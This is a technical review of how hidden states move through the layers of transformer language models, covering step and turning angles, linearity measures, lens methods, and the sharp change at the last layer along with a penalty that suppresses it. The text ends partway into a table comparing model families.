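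Turning the state by 26° without changing its length takes an update 45% as long as the state, so the step is small only in comparison with 90°. The update must also point slightly backwards, with a cosine of −0.22 to the state, because an update at right angles to the state would make it 11% longer for the same turn. A middle block that preserves length must therefore remove part of the existing state as well as add something new.

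The middle steps are smaller in deeper Pythia models, while the first and last steps stay about the same size. The average step angle over the middle layers is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so it should fall about sixfold from 6 to 36 layers. If the embedding and all updates had the same length and were at right angles to one another, simply adding them would lower the average only from 29° to 15°. Depth may not be the only cause of the smaller steps, because deeper Pythia models are generally wider too.

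The last step in these measurements probably includes the final norm. Liu and colleagues took the states from Hugging Face's `output_hidden_states` and describe the last entry as the state before the output head, which could mean before or after the norm. Their script would work in either case because it takes the final prediction directly from the model's logits. For the same model family, Quemy treats the last transition as the last block and the final norm combined. The angle near 90° at the end therefore doesn't measure the last block alone. This doesn't affect the middle-layer averages, which leave out the first and last steps.

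### Whether the steps are equal

To find out whether all tokens behave alike, Liu and colleagues treated each token's 24 step angles as one vector and applied PCA to these vectors. The tokens formed two clusters. One contained 99.6% of the tokens and lay near the idealized token that turns by 26° at every middle layer. The other 0.4% lay near an idealized token that turns by 26° at each of six layers and then does not turn for the next sixteen.

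The researchers checked some tokens from the small cluster and found that they were the first tokens of documents. First tokens can't make up the whole cluster, though, because the 4,800 documents have only 4,800 of them, or about 0.24% of the two million tokens. The blocks may still have updated these tokens' states even though the step angle is near zero, because the first token's state vector is so long that an ordinary update hardly turns it.

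The clusters separate tokens that keep turning from tokens that stop, but they don't show that the turns are equal. A token that alternately turned by 15° and 37° would have the same average angle as one that turned by 26° every time, and could easily fall in the large cluster.

In most trained models, the distance between successive hidden states grows with depth, because the states themselves grow roughly exponentially. Aubry and colleagues contrast this with residual networks for image classification, where earlier work had found roughly equal spacing. In the language models, the steps can be equal at most in angle, as they are for a point that moves outwards along a spiral by the same angle each time.

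### Whether neighbouring updates point the same way

The large turning angles in Pythia count against smooth dynamics, but Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they had no calibrated reference for comparison.

The step angle gives a rough baseline for the turning angle. Suppose that a state keeps its length and turns by 26° at each layer. If it always continues in the same direction, it moves along a circle and its updates also turn by 26° per layer, so even a smooth path with steps of this size would have turning angles near 26° rather than zero. If it moves in a new random direction at every layer, the turning angle is about 93°, slightly over 90° because each update has to point a little backwards to keep the state's length constant.

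The average of about 102° that Patrawala and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B is on the far side of the random value.

Aubry and colleagues nevertheless found that training makes paths straighter overall. On 1,200 prompts from six benchmarks, their line-shape score, which is lower for straighter paths, averaged 6.54 in untrained models and 4.25 in trained ones. Orthogonal updates would average about 5.8 over the models they list, so the paths were less straight than this baseline before training and straighter than it afterward. In Pythia-12B, the path gradually straightened during training.

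The final normalization could exaggerate or hide part of the difference between trained and untrained models. In Aubry and colleagues' formulas, the last state comes after this normalization, so the last recorded step may be mostly a change in length. In a 32-layer random walk, one such step would lower the score from 5.7 to 4.9 if it lengthened the state, or raise the score to 7.0 if it shortened the state. Repeating the calculation without the last step would show whether the normalization affects the comparison.

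The two findings are compatible because the line-shape score depends on all pairs of updates, not just neighbouring ones. In a 32-layer model whose neighbouring updates have a cosine of −0.2, as in Llama 3.1 8B, an average cosine of only 0.04 between all other pairs would be enough for a score of 4.25. The 465 other pairs outnumber the 31 neighbouring ones, so a weak common direction outweighs the local reversals. The path zigzags from layer to layer but drifts steadily over longer stretches.

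To explain the straightening, Aubry and colleagues computed the Jacobian of each block's update, which describes how the update responds to small changes in the incoming state. The update excludes the state that the residual connection carries over. They then found the directions that each Jacobian amplifies most. In trained models, but not in untrained ones, these directions largely match between blocks, especially adjacent ones. They call this match "coupling", and it correlates with benchmark scores across models (R² = 0.80).

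Coupling would produce a regular path if each update equalled J times the current state and all blocks had the same J. The final state would then be

h_L = (I + J)^L h_0

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. A state that started along an eigenvector of J would move in a straight line and grow exponentially.

This derivation has a gap for models that normalize each sublayer's input. In Pythia's parallel blocks, both sublayers normalize the incoming state before using it, so doubling one token's state while leaving the others alone has almost no effect on that token's update. The update therefore has almost no slope in the direction of the state, so J times the state is close to zero, and the formula predicts that the state hardly moves. Coupling shows that blocks respond similarly to small changes, but not that they add similar updates.

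### Three accounts of what depth is for

Liu and colleagues used their measurements to choose between three accounts of how a language model uses its layers.

| Account | What a layer does | Effect of more layers | Part of the loss due to limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Builds a more abstract result from an earlier one | New stages appear after the existing ones | Depends on the data |
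| Smooth dynamics | Moves the state a short way along a continuous curve | The steps become shorter and more accurate | Proportional to 1/L³ after full training |
| Averaging | Makes its own noisy estimate of the whole change | The model averages more estimates, each with less weight | Proportional to 1/L |

Almost all tokens kept moving through the middle layers, and all the middle steps shrank in deeper models. If composition were dominant, simple inputs should need fewer layers than difficult ones, and a deeper model should repeat a shallower model's early steps before adding new ones. The researchers therefore rejected composition for most layers, though not for the first and last.

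The other two accounts both predict shrinking steps but differ in how errors add up. In the first, L short straight steps follow a smooth curve, and each misses it by an amount proportional to 1/L². If these errors are independent, their sum is only about √L times as large as a single error, so it scales as about 1/L^1.5. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error in the final state, so the errors add loss proportional to 1/L³. Under averaging, each layer contributes an error proportional to 1/L, so the sum scales as about 1/√L and the added loss as 1/L.

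To see which exponent fits, Liu and colleagues used published results for Chinchilla, a family of language models trained at many sizes. They modelled the loss as

loss = c_m / m^α + c_L / L^β + c_D / D^γ + E

where m is the width of the model, D is the amount of training data and E is the loss that no model can remove. After they left out the 40 data points with the highest losses, 203 remained. The depth exponent β came to 1.2 ± 0.3, and the fitted losses were off by 0.4% on average. When the researchers counted L − 2 layers, on the grounds that the first and last do something else, β was 1.1 ± 0.2. Both values are close to the prediction for averaging and far from 3.

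The fit is less certain than its small error suggests. In the Chinchilla models, depth increases roughly as width to the power 0.67, so the data do not cleanly separate their effects. Refitting the model to resampled data gave β = 1.01 ± 0.02. This spread is far narrower than the original uncertainty, and its centre is well below the original estimate of 1.2, so the original, wider interval is safer to use. The hidden states and the losses also come from different model families.

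### The toy-model test

Liu and colleagues next trained small "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher" network with 128 layers. The teacher and students were all residual networks without attention, and each layer was an MLP that worked on 32 dimensions. In one version, all layers of the teacher had the same weights, so its states followed a smooth curve. In the other, each layer had independent random weights, so its states moved like a random walk.

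With the random-walk teacher, the students' depth exponent was close to 1 in all conditions. Their hidden states also resembled Pythia's, with similar step angles at every layer, average steps inversely proportional to depth, and turning angles near 90°. With the smooth teacher, the exponent rose to about 3 when training converged. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models probably use most of their layers for averaging.

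In the same experiments, students of the smooth teacher had smaller turning angles than the other students, but the angles were still far from zero. The researchers suggest that limited training or symmetries in the network could explain why they were not closer to zero. Large turning angles in a language model therefore do not rule out an underlying smooth process.

The smooth teacher also gave an exponent near 1 when its target probabilities were sharply peaked on a few outputs. Students trained on these targets learned so slowly that they had not converged, and the remaining training error hid the effect of step size. Liu and colleagues argue that the depth term in the scaling law describes models after convergence, when smooth dynamics should give an exponent of 3. But next-token probabilities are also often sharply peaked, so it is uncertain whether language models converge.

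In another experiment, they gave each student block a second MLP so that it could estimate the halfway point of a step before completing it, as numerical solvers do to follow smooth curves more accurately. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher but stayed near 1 with the random-walk teacher. Making the same change in a family of language models would be a better test for smooth dynamics, and it wouldn't rely on angles.

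If every layer estimates the same overall change, as averaging assumes, all pairs of updates should share a common part, however far apart the layers are. Comparing only neighbouring updates cannot test this. For example, if 4% of each update's squared length is common to all layers, every pair has a cosine of 0.04 and each turning angle is about 88°, which is almost the same as in a random walk with no common part. Without a common part, steps that shrink as 1/L would also carry the state less far in deeper models, because the net distance of a random walk grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The straightening that Aubry and colleagues report is consistent with a common part, but an average over all pairs does not show whether distant layers share it equally.

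Liu and colleagues accept that layers may form groups with different functions and that averaging may happen within each group. To illustrate this, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored one original hidden state at a time and measured the probability of "Seattle". In Pythia-12B, restoring the subject's states raised that probability in an earlier group of layers, and restoring the state of "downtown" raised it in a later one. The test did not work on five smaller models because they gave "Seattle" too little probability. Recovery across a range of layers is weak evidence that the layers duplicate one another's work, because the residual stream carries information forward after a single layer has written it.

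### Linear maps and the part that is carried over

Some researchers call the middle layers linear, meaning that one matrix converts every state entering a layer into the state leaving it. A path through linear layers can still bend. For example, rotating all states by 90° is linear, but a state rotated this way repeatedly moves around a square.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, found that a matrix predicts the next layer's states almost perfectly. They centred the states X and Y of two consecutive layers, scaled each set to a total squared length of 1, and found the matrix A that minimizes the squared error:

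linearity score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

The score was about 0.99 in GPT, Llama, OPT, BLOOM and other decoder models. It fell considerably when the incoming states were subtracted and only the updates were predicted. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the same two measurements to models that process images as well as text.

The score falls because, for whole states, it mostly measures how much of the state the residual connection carries over. If every update were 10% as long as the state, at right angles to it and completely unpredictable, copying the old state with a slight rescaling would still give a score of 0.99. Two other effects can raise the score. If the sample includes first tokens with extremely long states, a matrix that predicts those few tokens well gets a high score even if it predicts the rest badly. And if the sample has no more tokens than the state has dimensions, some matrix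 usually fits it perfectly.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the average linearity score for whole states fell during pretraining in every model they examined, while the paths in Pythia-12B became straighter. Fine-tuning on specific tasks made the updates more linear again.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with an extra penalty on the angle between the states of consecutive layers. The penalty made these states more similar, as intended, but the updates became less linear, so a small step does not mean that a layer does something simple. The researchers suggest that the models made up for the smaller differences between layers with more nonlinear processing. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for a model with 650 million parameters and from 41.1 to 42.8 for one with 150 million.

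Kayal and Dashti tested a stricter form of linearity, with one matrix for all layers instead of one for each. They fitted such a matrix for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 100 questions per subject. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the matrix explained none of the first step, 35% of the second, 48% of the third, about 99% of each middle step and 73% of the last. The median over all steps was at least 98.7% in each of seven Qwen and Llama models.

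These percentages also refer to the whole state. Kayal and Dashti compared the matrix with a baseline that predicts no change. On five subjects, the average error was 19.0% of the state's length for the matrix and 24.5% for the baseline, so the matrix removed only about a fifth of the baseline's error. This comparison covers all layers together, and by their figures the first three steps and the last produce nearly half of the matrix's average error. In the middle layers, explaining 99% corresponds to an error of about 10% of the state's length. The baseline would do equally well wherever an update is 10% as long as the state. A baseline for the middle layers alone would show how much the matrix adds there.

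A nonlinear method was also tested and had an error of at least 64%. Because this flexible method fit much worse than a simple one, it was probably unsuitable for the data, so its failure is not evidence that the layers are linear.

### Rotation, stretching and noise

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, describe the path with a rotation, a stretch and a random error. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each through the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium, leaving out the final norm. The paths stayed close to a common average. Keeping only the main 256 of 1,024 directions at every layer preserved most of the model's predictions.

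One method predicts a later state by expressing the current one in the main directions of its layer, multiplying each coordinate by the ratio of the two layers' spreads, and rebuilding the state with the later layer's main directions. The predicted and real states formed similar-looking clouds, and a linear classifier told them apart with only 46% to 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

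The method guarantees much of this agreement. If the states at layer t form the matrix UₜΣₜVₜᵀ, where Uₜ contains the main directions, Σₜ the spreads and Vₜ the positions of the individual texts, then for a later layer s

predicted states = UₛΣₛVₜᵀ

real states = UₛΣₛVₛᵀ

Both clouds of hidden states have the same principal directions and the same spread along each, regardless of what the layers between them do. Only the errors for individual texts can show whether the model moves states in a regular way.

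Those errors looked random, with a bell-shaped distribution around zero. Their variance depended only on the layer being predicted and grew by about 20% with each layer. So predicting layer 20 from layer 19 is no more accurate than predicting it from layer 10. On a smooth path, the error should shrink as the starting layer gets closer to the predicted one. Sarfati and colleagues nevertheless turn the model into a continuous equation with noise that accumulates gradually. In that equation, one layer adds only about a sixth of the error variance they measured over one layer. Some of the measured error may come from the method, which matches main directions by rank and fails when two of them swap ranks.

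Quemy's simulations show that a fitted rule of motion makes errors about each token that persist from layer to layer. Starting from real embeddings in Pythia-160M, Quemy applied the rule 12 times and added new random noise each time. Halfway through the network, the simulated tokens were only 53% as spread out as the real ones. When each simulated token instead received one real token's sequence of errors, the spread was between 93% and 119% of the real value at every layer before the last.

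Sarfati and colleagues also ran GPT-2 with random weights and saw straight, nearly parallel paths. They judged straightness from plots in a few dimensions, where sideways movement can disappear, while Aubry and colleagues computed their score in the full space. This difference may explain why the result appears to contradict the finding that training makes paths straighter.

### How averaging and projection change the answer

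Predicting the update instead of the next state removes the advantage a method gets from carrying over the old state. Quemy did this for 64,000 individual states in Pythia-160M, using all 768 dimensions. An affine map explained between 45% and 92% of the variance of the updates, depending on the layer, and a neural network that could also learn nonlinear relationships explained 2 to 15 percentage points more. To find out how much the network missed, Quemy added a known nonlinear term to artificial data, and the network recovered 62% of it. Corrected for this shortfall, Quemy's estimates of the nonlinear share are about 17% for individual states and 3% for averaged trajectories. Much of what remains unexplained for individual states must depend on other tokens, which the prediction does not use.

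Averaging hides nonlinearity because averages cover a smaller range than the states behind them, and a curve looks nearly straight over a short range. For example, a layer might add x + x²/10 to a coordinate x. If individual values of x have a standard deviation of 3 around zero, the squared term contributes 15% of the variance of the update. Averaging each vocabulary token over many contexts might leave averages with a standard deviation of only 0.3. If the contexts vary equally for every token, the squared term then adds nearly the same constant to each average and contributes about 0.2% of the variance.

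Projecting hidden states onto a few principal components can make a linear layer look curved. Quemy's comparison of affine and quadratic maps is consistent with this. With 8 components, the affine map explained a median of 57% of the variance of the averaged updates, and the quadratic map explained 73%. With 64 components, the medians were 81% and 85%, so most of the quadratic map's advantage disappeared.

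In Pythia-410M, the quadratic map performed best on all 24 transitions with up to 32 components, but on only 9 with 64. With 64 components, the map has 2,145 coefficients per coordinate, and Quemy had only 9,549 trajectories to fit them. Reducing the Pythia-160M data to the same size caused a similar drop, so the drop in Pythia-410M reflects a shortage of data rather than a more linear model.

Quemy also tested whether each layer pushes states towards regions where many other states already lie. In the reduced space, the predicted movement pointed towards higher density for 48% of tokens, compared with 49% when Quemy paired each token's movement with the density around another token. The same test gave 100% on artificial data in which states were built to move towards higher density.

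### Which meanings of "smooth" hold up

The best-supported claim is that steps in the middle layers are small in angle compared with those in the first and last layers. In a 24-layer model they are still about 26°, and deeper models have smaller steps. The middle steps are only roughly equal in angle for most tokens, and they are unequal in distance in most trained models.

Updates from neighbouring layers do not generally point the same way. The measurements suggest that the hidden state makes many sharp local turns, with a weak overall drift that training strengthens, rather than following a smooth curve in short steps. Averaging over similar layers would explain this path, but only if distant layers share a common part, which nobody has yet shown.

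## The sharper change at the end

Shibata and colleagues suspect that the jump in step angle near the last layer is a flaw. They reason that if the middle layers contribute little, the last layer has to do too much. To test this, they measured the jump in existing models and then trained new models with a penalty against it.

### The jump rate

The score uses angular displacement, written Ψ_l for layer l. Starting at a chosen layer l, the jump rate adds up every increase in angular displacement from one layer to the next and ignores every decrease:

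ζ_l = 100 × [max(0, Ψ_l − Ψ_(l−1)) + ... + max(0, Ψ_L − Ψ_(L−1))]

The simplest version, ζ_L, contains only the last term. Shibata and colleagues regard a jump rate of 10 or more as large, because most middle layers have an angular displacement below 0.1.

One of the models they trained has 3.4 billion parameters and 30 layers. Its last four layers have these values:

| Layer | Angular displacement | Step angle | Increase × 100 |
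|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.0133 | 13.2° | |
| 28 | 0.0143 | 13.7° | 0.10 |
| 29 | 0.0237 | 17.7° | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.0758 | 32.0° | 5.21 |

So ζ_30 is 5.21, ζ_29 is 5.21 + 0.94 = 6.15, and ζ_28 is 6.25.

The jump rate measures how much the angle rises, not how large it is. A model that turned the state by 60° at every layer would score 0. So would a model whose updates were equally long and perpendicular to one another, because its step angle falls steadily with depth. In the example, if each update is perpendicular to the state it is added to, the update grows from 32% of the state's length at layer 29 to 62% at layer 30.

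The same increase in angle also raises the score more when the starting angle is larger. A rise from 10° to 20° adds 2.3 points, and a rise from 50° to 60° adds 7.1.

### Jumps in open-weight models

Shibata and colleagues ran eight models on 100 passages from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, and averaged the angular displacement over tokens. The table below matches scores to models by the order in which the researchers list them, with rows sorted by ζ_L. *Transformer事前学習における最終層隠れ状態ジャンプの抑制* (柴田, 矢野 and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the work, gives the same values for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-70B, Gemma-2B and DeepSeek-67B.

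| Model | ζ_L | ζ_(L−1) | ζ_(L−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 22.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 13.6 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-70B | 10.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.50 | 9.00 | 9.36 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 7.16 | 8.48 | 8.87 |
| Layerskip-Llama3.2-8B | 4.62 | 6.64 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 | 12.7 | 14.8 |

Two of the model names look wrong, because Meta did not release a Llama 3.2 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They probably refer to other Llama 3 releases.

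The DeepSeek-7B row cannot be correct. Each column adds a non-negative term to the column on its left, so the values should never fall from left to right, but in this row they do. They would be possible in the reverse order, so the columns may have been swapped.

In Gemma-7B, most of the rise comes one layer early. Angular displacement increases by about 0.12 at the second-to-last layer and by only 0.005 at the last, so the last two layers turn the state about equally far. Phi-2, which is not in the table, has a smaller jump at the third-to-last layer. Shibata and colleagues attribute these exceptions to unusual training, but they did not test this. The share of high-quality text in Gemma-7B's training data increased towards the end, and Phi-2 started from the weights of a smaller model. Gemma-2B has the highest ζ_L in the table, so the explanation for Gemma-7B works only if Gemma-2B's training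 data did not change in the same way.

The jump also appeared on Wikipedia text and on school science questions, so it does not depend on LAMBADA.

### Growth during training

The jump develops gradually. Shibata and colleagues measured ζ_L at five points in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers published intermediate versions:

| Share of training completed | Pythia 1B | Pythia 12B | OLMo 1B | OLMo 7B |
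|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 6.06 | 4.94 |
| 40% | 2.79 | 2.23 | 7.84 | 6.40 |
| 60% | 5.37 | 4.55 | 8.84 | 7.63 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 9.11 | 10.3 | 9.14 |
| 100% | 11.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 10.3 |

Longer training means both more text and more weight updates. To separate the two, the researchers trained two models with 170 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. One received 20,000 updates from large batches and had a jump rate of 1.93. The other received 200,000 updates from batches a tenth of the size and had a jump rate of 7.24. The second model's rate had already reached 4.13 after 50,000 updates, when it had processed only a quarter of the text, so the amount of text does not explain the difference.

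The number of updates may not be the direct cause either. 柴田 and colleagues note that only the batch size setting differed. With the same learning rate and weight decay, the weights of the model with ten times as many updates could move much further, and weight decay was applied to them ten times as often. The other model may have been less fully trained. The comparison also used only one run of each kind.

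Across model families, neither the number of updates nor the number of training tokens predicts the size of the jump. OLMo 7B scored 4.94 at its first measurement, after 110,000 updates and about 490 billion tokens. Pythia 1B scored 11.2 after 143,000 updates and 300 billion tokens.

### Before or after the final norm

The final norm can rotate a state, so the size of the jump depends on whether the last state is taken before or after that norm. Shibata and colleagues' formula for the output probabilities applies RMSNorm to h_L, so h_L is the state before the final norm. But they do not explain how they extracted the states of the open-weight models, and the list that the Transformers library returns can end with a normalized state. It is therefore unclear whether the last state measured in those models comes before or after the norm.

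If their last states were normalized, the reported jumps would include a rotation that no block produced. Gains of 1 and 3, for example, can produce a rotation of 27°, an angular displacement of 0.053, which is about as large as the whole jump in the 3.4-billion-parameter model. The jump in Llama-3.2-1B is too large for gains of this kind to explain alone. In *Transformer LLMの内部挙動改善*, 柴田, 高橋 and colleagues (2025) measured an angular displacement of 0.27 (about 63°) at that model's last layer, 4.14 times the value at the layer before. This implies a jump rate of about 20.5, close to the 20.6 in the later work.

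Some measurements suggest the jump is not just an effect of the final norm. The norm comes after the last block, so it cannot cause the rise at the second-to-last layer of Gemma-7B or the smaller rise at the same point in the 70B Llama model. Ning and colleagues also saw the state's length increase steeply in the last block, before normalization, although a state can grow longer without changing direction.

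Shibata and colleagues probably measured Pythia before the final norm, unless the 1B and 410M models differ greatly. Liu and colleagues found a last step of nearly 90° (an angular displacement of about 0.5) in Pythia-410M, probably with the final norm included. If Pythia 1B had a similar last step, its ζ_L of 11.2 would require a second-to-last step of about 77°, far more than a typical middle step.

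### Why the state might turn at the end

The simplest explanation is that the last state has to point in the directions that the unembedding uses to compute the logits. Earlier states do not have to, as long as later blocks can use them.

Earlier states also affect more predictions. The next block reads a token's state at that token's own position, and its attention sublayer also reads it from every later position. A block that overwrites information can therefore harm both the current prediction and later ones. After the last block, only the final norm and the unembedding read the state, so the last block can discard everything the current prediction does not need.

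The last layers may also adjust the model's confidence by raising the leading token's logit or lowering the others'. The final norm cancels any change in the length of the last state, so the model can become more confident only by turning that state towards the direction that separates the leading token from the others.

This turn can be small, however. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions and normalization gains of 1, so that the normalized state has length 64, and the unembedding rows for two competing tokens differ by a vector of length 1. If the state is at 89.1° to that vector, the two logits differ by 1, and the leading token gets 73% of the probability that the two tokens share. Turning the state 3.6° closer to the vector raises the difference to 5 and the leading token's share to over 99%. A model can therefore sharpen a choice between two tokens without turning the state by 30° or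 60°, though reshaping the probabilities of the whole vocabulary may require a larger turn than in this example.

Layerskip partly tests the first explanation. Its training makes every layer predict the next token through the same output matrix, so its middle states should already match the unembedding fairly well. Its jump rate is low, at 4.62, but not zero. Matching the unembedding may therefore explain part of the jump, but a fair comparison would need the same model without this training.

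In another experiment, Shibata and colleagues penalized only the angular displacement of the last block, and the jump moved to the block before it. This fits the idea that the last block is free to discard information. If the last block hardly changes the state, the block before it is effectively the last one.

### New information or new coordinates

A large turn at the end could mean that the model is still computing its answer. It could also be a change of coordinates, in which the model has already computed the answer and is moving it into the directions that the unembedding reads.

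If the last block applied the same rotation R to every state, it would add no information. With equal gains, the final norm commutes with rotation, so

W · Norm(Rh) = (WR) · Norm(h)

The model would make the same predictions if it skipped the last block and used WR as its unembedding matrix. A model that uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding has less freedom to do this, because changing the matrix would also change the starting states.

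The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final norm and the unembedding to an intermediate state h_l. If the prediction is poor, the state may lack the answer or may hold it in other directions, and the logit lens does not distinguish the two cases. When 柴田 and colleagues read Llama-3.2-1B's prediction one layer early, its accuracy on LAMBADA was about 38% lower than at the last layer. Both causes could contribute to that loss.

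They also traced the predictions for the phrase "at the top" at the end of a sentence about a cat. For "at", the leading token was "on" until the last layer changed it. For "the" and "top", the correct token had already led for the previous three or four readings. The state turned sharply at the last layer in all three cases, so a large turn does not require a change in the leading token.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for a change of coordinates. It first passes the state through an affine map that researchers train separately for each layer:

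h̃_l = (I + A_l) h_l + b_l

The tuned lens then applies the model's final norm and unembedding. Training adjusts A_l and b_l to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. If A_l and b_l are zero, this is the ordinary logit lens. When the tuned lens predicts the model's final token and the logit lens does not, the state contains enough information for an affine map to recover that token.

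Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the two lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the maps on 226 million tokens and divided each network into three phases, which covered on average the first 20%, the middle 59% and the last 21% of the layers. At layer 1, the trained lens ranked the final token first at about 28% to 33% of positions. In the middle phase this share rose to about 56%, while the logit lens ranked the token first at only 3% to 10% of positions. In the last phase the logit lens's share rose to 30% to 50%, approaching that of the trained lens.

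By this measure, both kinds of change occur in the last phase. For roughly half the positions, an affine map could already extract the final token before the last phase, so much of the remaining change may consist of moving it into the right directions. For the rest, the map did not rank the final token first, and the later layers still had to determine it. With depth, the trained lens also became more likely to rank the final token first when it was among the top five candidates. At layer 1, the final token was in the top five twice as often as it was in first place. In the last phase, this ratio fell to between 1.2 and 1.5.

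The early results overstate how much the model has computed. A linear map from the current token's embedding to the vocabulary can learn which words commonly follow which, as Elhage and colleagues described for a model with no blocks. At layer 1, the trained lens may therefore be making its own simple prediction from the current token. The lens can also understate how much the model has computed, because it misses information that only a nonlinear calculation could extract.

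The updates give more direct evidence of what changes at the end. Lombardo and colleagues recorded each update as the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, which excludes the final norm. In the last phase, updates became up to ten times as long, and in seven of the eight models they concentrated in fewer directions. The MLPs contributed more than attention. The cosine between the update and the incoming state was closest to zero in the middle phase for seven models, and furthest from zero in the last phase for all eight. Lombardo and colleagues report only the cosine's absolute value, so the updates could be strengthening the existing state or erasing it.

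The boundary of the last phase is less certain. Lombardo and colleagues located it by comparing the directions in which the lens maps A_l of neighbouring layers make their largest corrections. The similarity fell near the end, which they interpret as the prediction moving towards the unembedding. But the trained lens needs less correction nearer the output, so A_l should shrink, and its main directions may become poorly defined. Because the comparison ignores the size of A_l, this alone could lower the similarity. The last phase also covers about a fifth of the network, so averages over it do not isolate the jump, which occupies one or two layers.

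Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a newer method, uses the model's own derivatives instead of training a map to match the output, which gives it less room to learn word statistics by itself. According to *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, it computes how small changes in an intermediate state affect the final state and averages the resulting matrices over many prompts. It then multiplies the intermediate state by the average matrix and applies the final norm and the unembedding. Applying the lens just before the last block could help show how much of that block's effect is the same linear change for every text.

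### Training a model without the jump

Further training can reduce the jump in a finished model. 柴田 and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on another 10 million tokens with two added goals, to make each layer's logit-lens prediction resemble the original model's output and to keep each step short relative to the state. The angular displacement at the last layer fell from 0.27 to 0.058, and a three-dimensional PCA plot showed the states settling near the end instead of making a long final step. After this training, reading the prediction one layer early lowered accuracy by only 9%. Accuracy at the last layer fell below the original model's, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of training text.

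Shibata and colleagues then applied a penalty from the start of training. Their loss function is

loss = prediction loss + λ · (w_1Ψ_1 + ... + w_LΨ_L)

where the weights w_l add up to 1 and grow with depth in proportion to e^(αl). With α = 0, every layer has the same weight. With α = 1, the last layer has 63% of the weight, the one before it 23%, and the third-to-last 9%. With α = 3, the last layer has 95%. The researchers set λ to 1 and trained Llama-type models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The scores below are averages over nine language tasks, and the penalized models use α = 1.

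| Model | Layers | ζ_L without penalty | ζ_L with penalty | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170M | 12 | 7.24 | 0.00 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 1B | 16 | 5.42 | 0.00 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| 3.4B | 30 | 5.21 | 0.00 | 60.2 | 60.8 |

In the largest model, the angular displacement of layer 30 fell from 0.0758 to 0.0018, reducing the step angle from 32° to about 5°. A model of this kind can therefore perform well without a large jump. This is the experiment's firmest result because it depends only on the scores not getting worse.

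The evidence that the penalty improves performance is weaker. Shibata and colleagues repeated the smallest experiment with ten random seeds, and the average gain was 0.41 points (p = 0.034 in a one-sided test). The seed used for the table above gave a gain of 1.0, and the penalized model did worse with three of the ten seeds. More than half of the average gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions whose scores varied widely across seeds. On the other eight tasks, the average gain was about 0.2 points. Across seeds, the overall gain had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, as large as the gain at 3.4 billion parameters, where the researchers pretrained only one model of each kind. At that size, scores fell on three of the nine tasks. The researchers also trained five more pairs of small models on a different collection of web text, and the penalized model had the higher average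 score in all five.

After instruction tuning, the penalized 3.4-billion-parameter model also scored higher than the ordinary one when GPT-4 graded their answers, averaging 4.67 against 4.28. The jump remained in the ordinary model (5.14) and did not return in the penalized one. Scores were similar across five instruction-tuning seeds, but all five comparisons used the same two pretrained models, so another pair might not differ in the same way.

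Even if the gain is real, the experiment does not show that the jump was hurting the models' performance, because the penalty acts on every layer and changes training as a whole. Shibata and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the middle layers do more. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model, most of the first 26 layers turned the state slightly further than they did without the penalty. At layer 14, the distance rose from 0.0362 to 0.0397, an increase of about one degree.

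The 170-million-parameter model with equal weights on all layers is a problem for this explanation. Its angular displacement fell at every layer, from 0.256 to 0.030 at the first and from 0.075 to 0.015 at the fifth. By the researchers' own measure, its middle layers did far less. Yet it scored 48.3 on average, compared with 47.5 for the ordinary model. On the other text collection, the same penalty lowered the score from 46.4 to 46.2. Large changes in angular displacement thus had little effect on performance.

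The steps are small, but in the equal-weight model the twelve angles add up to almost 200°, enough in principle for the state to end up pointing in any direction. A model can also reduce the penalty by making its hidden states longer, because an update of the same length then turns them less. The scores do not show whether this happened, and Shibata and colleagues do not report the lengths of the states.

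The penalized models also had a lower prediction loss than the ordinary ones when the prediction was read at any intermediate layer. Near the end, this follows partly from the penalty itself. If the last block turns the state by only 5°, the state before it already points in nearly the final direction, so reading the prediction there raises the loss only slightly. The improvement in earlier layers is more informative, and it fits the view that the penalty makes the model move its answer into the unembedding's directions sooner.

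The penalty added almost no training time but increased memory use by 36% for the largest model, because the computer had to keep the states of all layers.

Comparing penalties of equal strength at different depths would better test whether the jump itself does harm. If penalizing the middle layers helped as much as penalizing the last ones, the gain would come from limiting rotation in general. Penalizing the last layer alone would be another useful comparison. Shibata and colleagues tried this and report that it moved the jump, but they don't report how well the model performed.

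## Comparing model families

The jump near the last layer and most other trajectory measurements vary widely between models. Some of this variation comes from design choices that would change the measurements even if two models did the same computation.

### Design choices that change the curves

In this table, d is the number of dimensions of the hidden state.

| Family | Normalization | Position of the norms | Attention and MLP | First state, h_0 |
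|---|---|---|---|---|
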